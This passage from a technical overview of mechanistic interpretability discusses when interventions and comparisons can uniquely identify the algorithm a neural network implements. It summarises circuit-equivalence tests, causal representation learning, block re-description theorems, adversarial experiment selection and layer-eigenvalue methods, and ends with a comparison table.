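If many circuits can carry out one algorithm, comparing whole families of circuits may be better than comparing individual ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

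The test makes variants of each model by changing only components outside its circuit. It then checks whether a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of that model than to a variant of the second. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into the other's. The score is 1 if neither is closer on average, as expected when the models share an algorithm, and 0 if the first model's variants are always closer to each other.

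The researchers tried the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

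On indirect object identification, pairs of GPT-2 models scored 0.73 on average and pairs of Pythia models scored 0.92, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. These scores are weaker evidence than the list experiment, because models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

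A theorem explains what the comparison can establish. Let d be the difference that remains between two models' representations after the best linear fit. The distance between their interpretations is then at least

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip + 1).

Here Δ is the difference between the models' outputs, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each model's representations and outputs fail to predict one another linearly, and Lip limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the representation. A large d that these terms don't explain means that the interpretations differ. A small d is weaker evidence that they match, because the matching upper limit includes a term for how much the implementations of a single interpretation can vary. This term is large for a very abstract description, so we may be unsure whether two models with similar representations use the same algorithm.

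### What separate changes can recover

Positive results come from causal representation learning, where researchers study when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. They assume that an unknown function maps hidden concepts to observations, and they try to recover the concepts by inverting it. Joshi and colleagues report that this is impossible without further assumptions. For example, if two independent concepts follow bell curves of the same width, any rotation of them gives another independent pair that also follows bell curves of that width, so observations alone cannot determine which pair is the right one.

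Interventions that change concepts separately can single out one mechanism. Suppose we don't know the coordinates for gender and number in the earlier example. "The man" and "the woman" differ by (6, 0). If "the men" is at (−3, 1), it differs from "the man" by (0, 2). These two differences give us both axes. We still don't know which concept to list first or what size counts as one unit, so we have recovered the variables only up to permutation and rescaling, but neither ambiguity matters to an explanation. If every pair in the data changed both gender and number, as "the man" and "the women" do, we would find only the diagonal (6, 2).

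The interventions here change the text rather than the activations, so they identify the axes but do not replace activation patching. Using both methods could guard against parasite features such as the diagonal patch.

Results for non-linear functions usually require data from several different interventions. Many also assume one learned coordinate for each concept, and under that assumption they recover the concepts up to their order and a separate invertible change to each coordinate. Real models often spread a concept over several coordinates. For such cases, other theorems recover groups of coordinates, called blocks, but not the individual coordinates within each block. One theorem assumes that the blocks vary independently, and another that the observation is a sum of contributions, one from each block.

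*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves exactly when this remaining freedom is harmless for constructive abstractions in which each concept has its own block. A re-description is guaranteed to preserve every such abstraction if and only if it changes coordinates invertibly within each block and then, at most, reorders the coordinates. The researcher also has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

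A re-description that mixes blocks can make concepts harder to read and set. Suppose two on/off coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each stand for a separate concept. Let Y₁ be 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and let Y₂ be X₂. No information is lost, since X₁ is 1 exactly when Y₁ and Y₂ differ. But reading the first concept now takes both coordinates, and setting X₁ to 0 now means setting Y₁ to the current value of Y₂ rather than to a constant. The earlier translation of the same-or-different circuit mixed variables in the same way when it defined B₂ by whether D₁ and D₂ were equal.

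A re-description that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the first concept is whether X₁ and X₂ differ, and X₃ belongs to another block. If we flip both X₁ and X₂ whenever X₃ is 1, they still differ exactly when they did before. The theorem implies only that every re-description that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks.

Experimenters should therefore patch whole blocks and not attach meaning to single coordinates inside them. The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it doesn't help anyone find the blocks. In a small test on artificial data, the researchers trained one reference model and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. Edits chosen in the reference model had nearly the intended effect in all four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012.

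### Choosing experiments that separate the rivals

*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) states the general condition under which interventions single out one causal model, though its theory is not specific to neural networks. Even perfect data can narrow the candidates only to the true model's equivalence class, the set of models that predict the same results as the true model for every permitted intervention. If every pair of candidates makes different predictions for at least one permitted intervention, only the true model remains.

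The patch to M₁ separates two readings of the XOR circuit in this sense. Single-site patching cannot separate hypotheses that differ by a term in its blind space. Eslami also shows that adding a penalty for each intervention can leave more candidates remaining, because a small disagreement between them may not justify an experiment with a high penalty.

According to the theory, the best experiment to run next is also the one whose result the remaining candidates disagree about most. Ten experiments are enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to one if each rules out half of those remaining, but it may take 999 if each rules out only one. The guarantee applies only if the true model is among the candidates, which Méloux and colleagues could nearly ensure for XOR but nobody can ensure for a language model.

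### A unique answer that explains little

Uniqueness is also possible for quantities that are not mechanisms. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. They look for a list of features Ψ whose values at the next layer depend linearly on their values at this one:

Ψ(next layer) = AΨ(this layer) + Bu,

where u is the information that attention brings in from other tokens. A and B are tables of numbers. If such a list exists, the eigenvalues of A, which are the factors by which certain combinations of features grow or shrink at each layer, do not depend on the coordinates.

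For instance, suppose one feature doubles at each layer and another halves. If we describe them by their sum and difference instead, A changes from a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere to one with 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.75 elsewhere, but its eigenvalues are still 2 and 0.5. Dhor and Chen prove that researchers can estimate the eigenvalues, up to their order, from M samples with an error that shrinks like 1/√M, so four times the data halves the error.

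The estimates converged in all three language models tested, but only Qwen3-8B-Base matched the predicted rate. The combinations that go with the eigenvalues were poor explanations. They predicted the effects of ablation on indirect object identification better than random directions did, but worse than the directions along which activations vary most. The paper concludes that what can be identified is not the same as what can be readily understood.

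The proof also assumes that the list is closed, meaning that no feature at the next layer depends on anything outside the list. If the list is not closed, the method uses the best linear fit, and a different list could then give different eigenvalues. Even a perfect estimate of the eigenvalues would not identify an algorithm, because two networks with the same eigenvalues may still use their features for different purposes.

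Each condition in the table removes some alternatives, and none removes all of them.

| Condition | What it rules out | Can researchers test it in a trained network? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches keep activations natural | Explanations that work only through a hidden pathway | Partly, since unnatural combinations can escape detection | Liu and Chen |
| Alignment maps are linear | Maps that carry out the algorithm themselves, though not every parasite feature | Not by IIA alone, because the network's own variables may be non-linear | Sutter and colleagues |
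| Patches set several sites at once | Explanations that differ only in how the sites interact | Yes, at the cost of many more runs | Kadu and colleagues |
| Every pair of candidates disagrees about some permitted intervention | Every candidate except the true one | For a written list, yes, but not whether the true one is on it | Eslami |
| Circuits from one kind of input also work on another | Separate mechanisms inferred only from different connections | Yes | Makou and colleagues |
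| Variants of two models are equally close to each other | Algorithms that lead to clearly different representations | Yes, if the circuits are known | *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* |
| Concepts change separately in the data | Coordinates that mix concepts, leaving order and scale open | For concepts that researchers can name and vary | Joshi and colleagues |
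| Re-descriptions stay within known blocks | Changes of coordinates that alter what a block means | Yes, once the blocks are known | *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* |
| The feature list is closed from layer to layer | Any other set of eigenvalues, but not other algorithms | Approximately, by measuring the error of the linear fit | Dhor and Chen |
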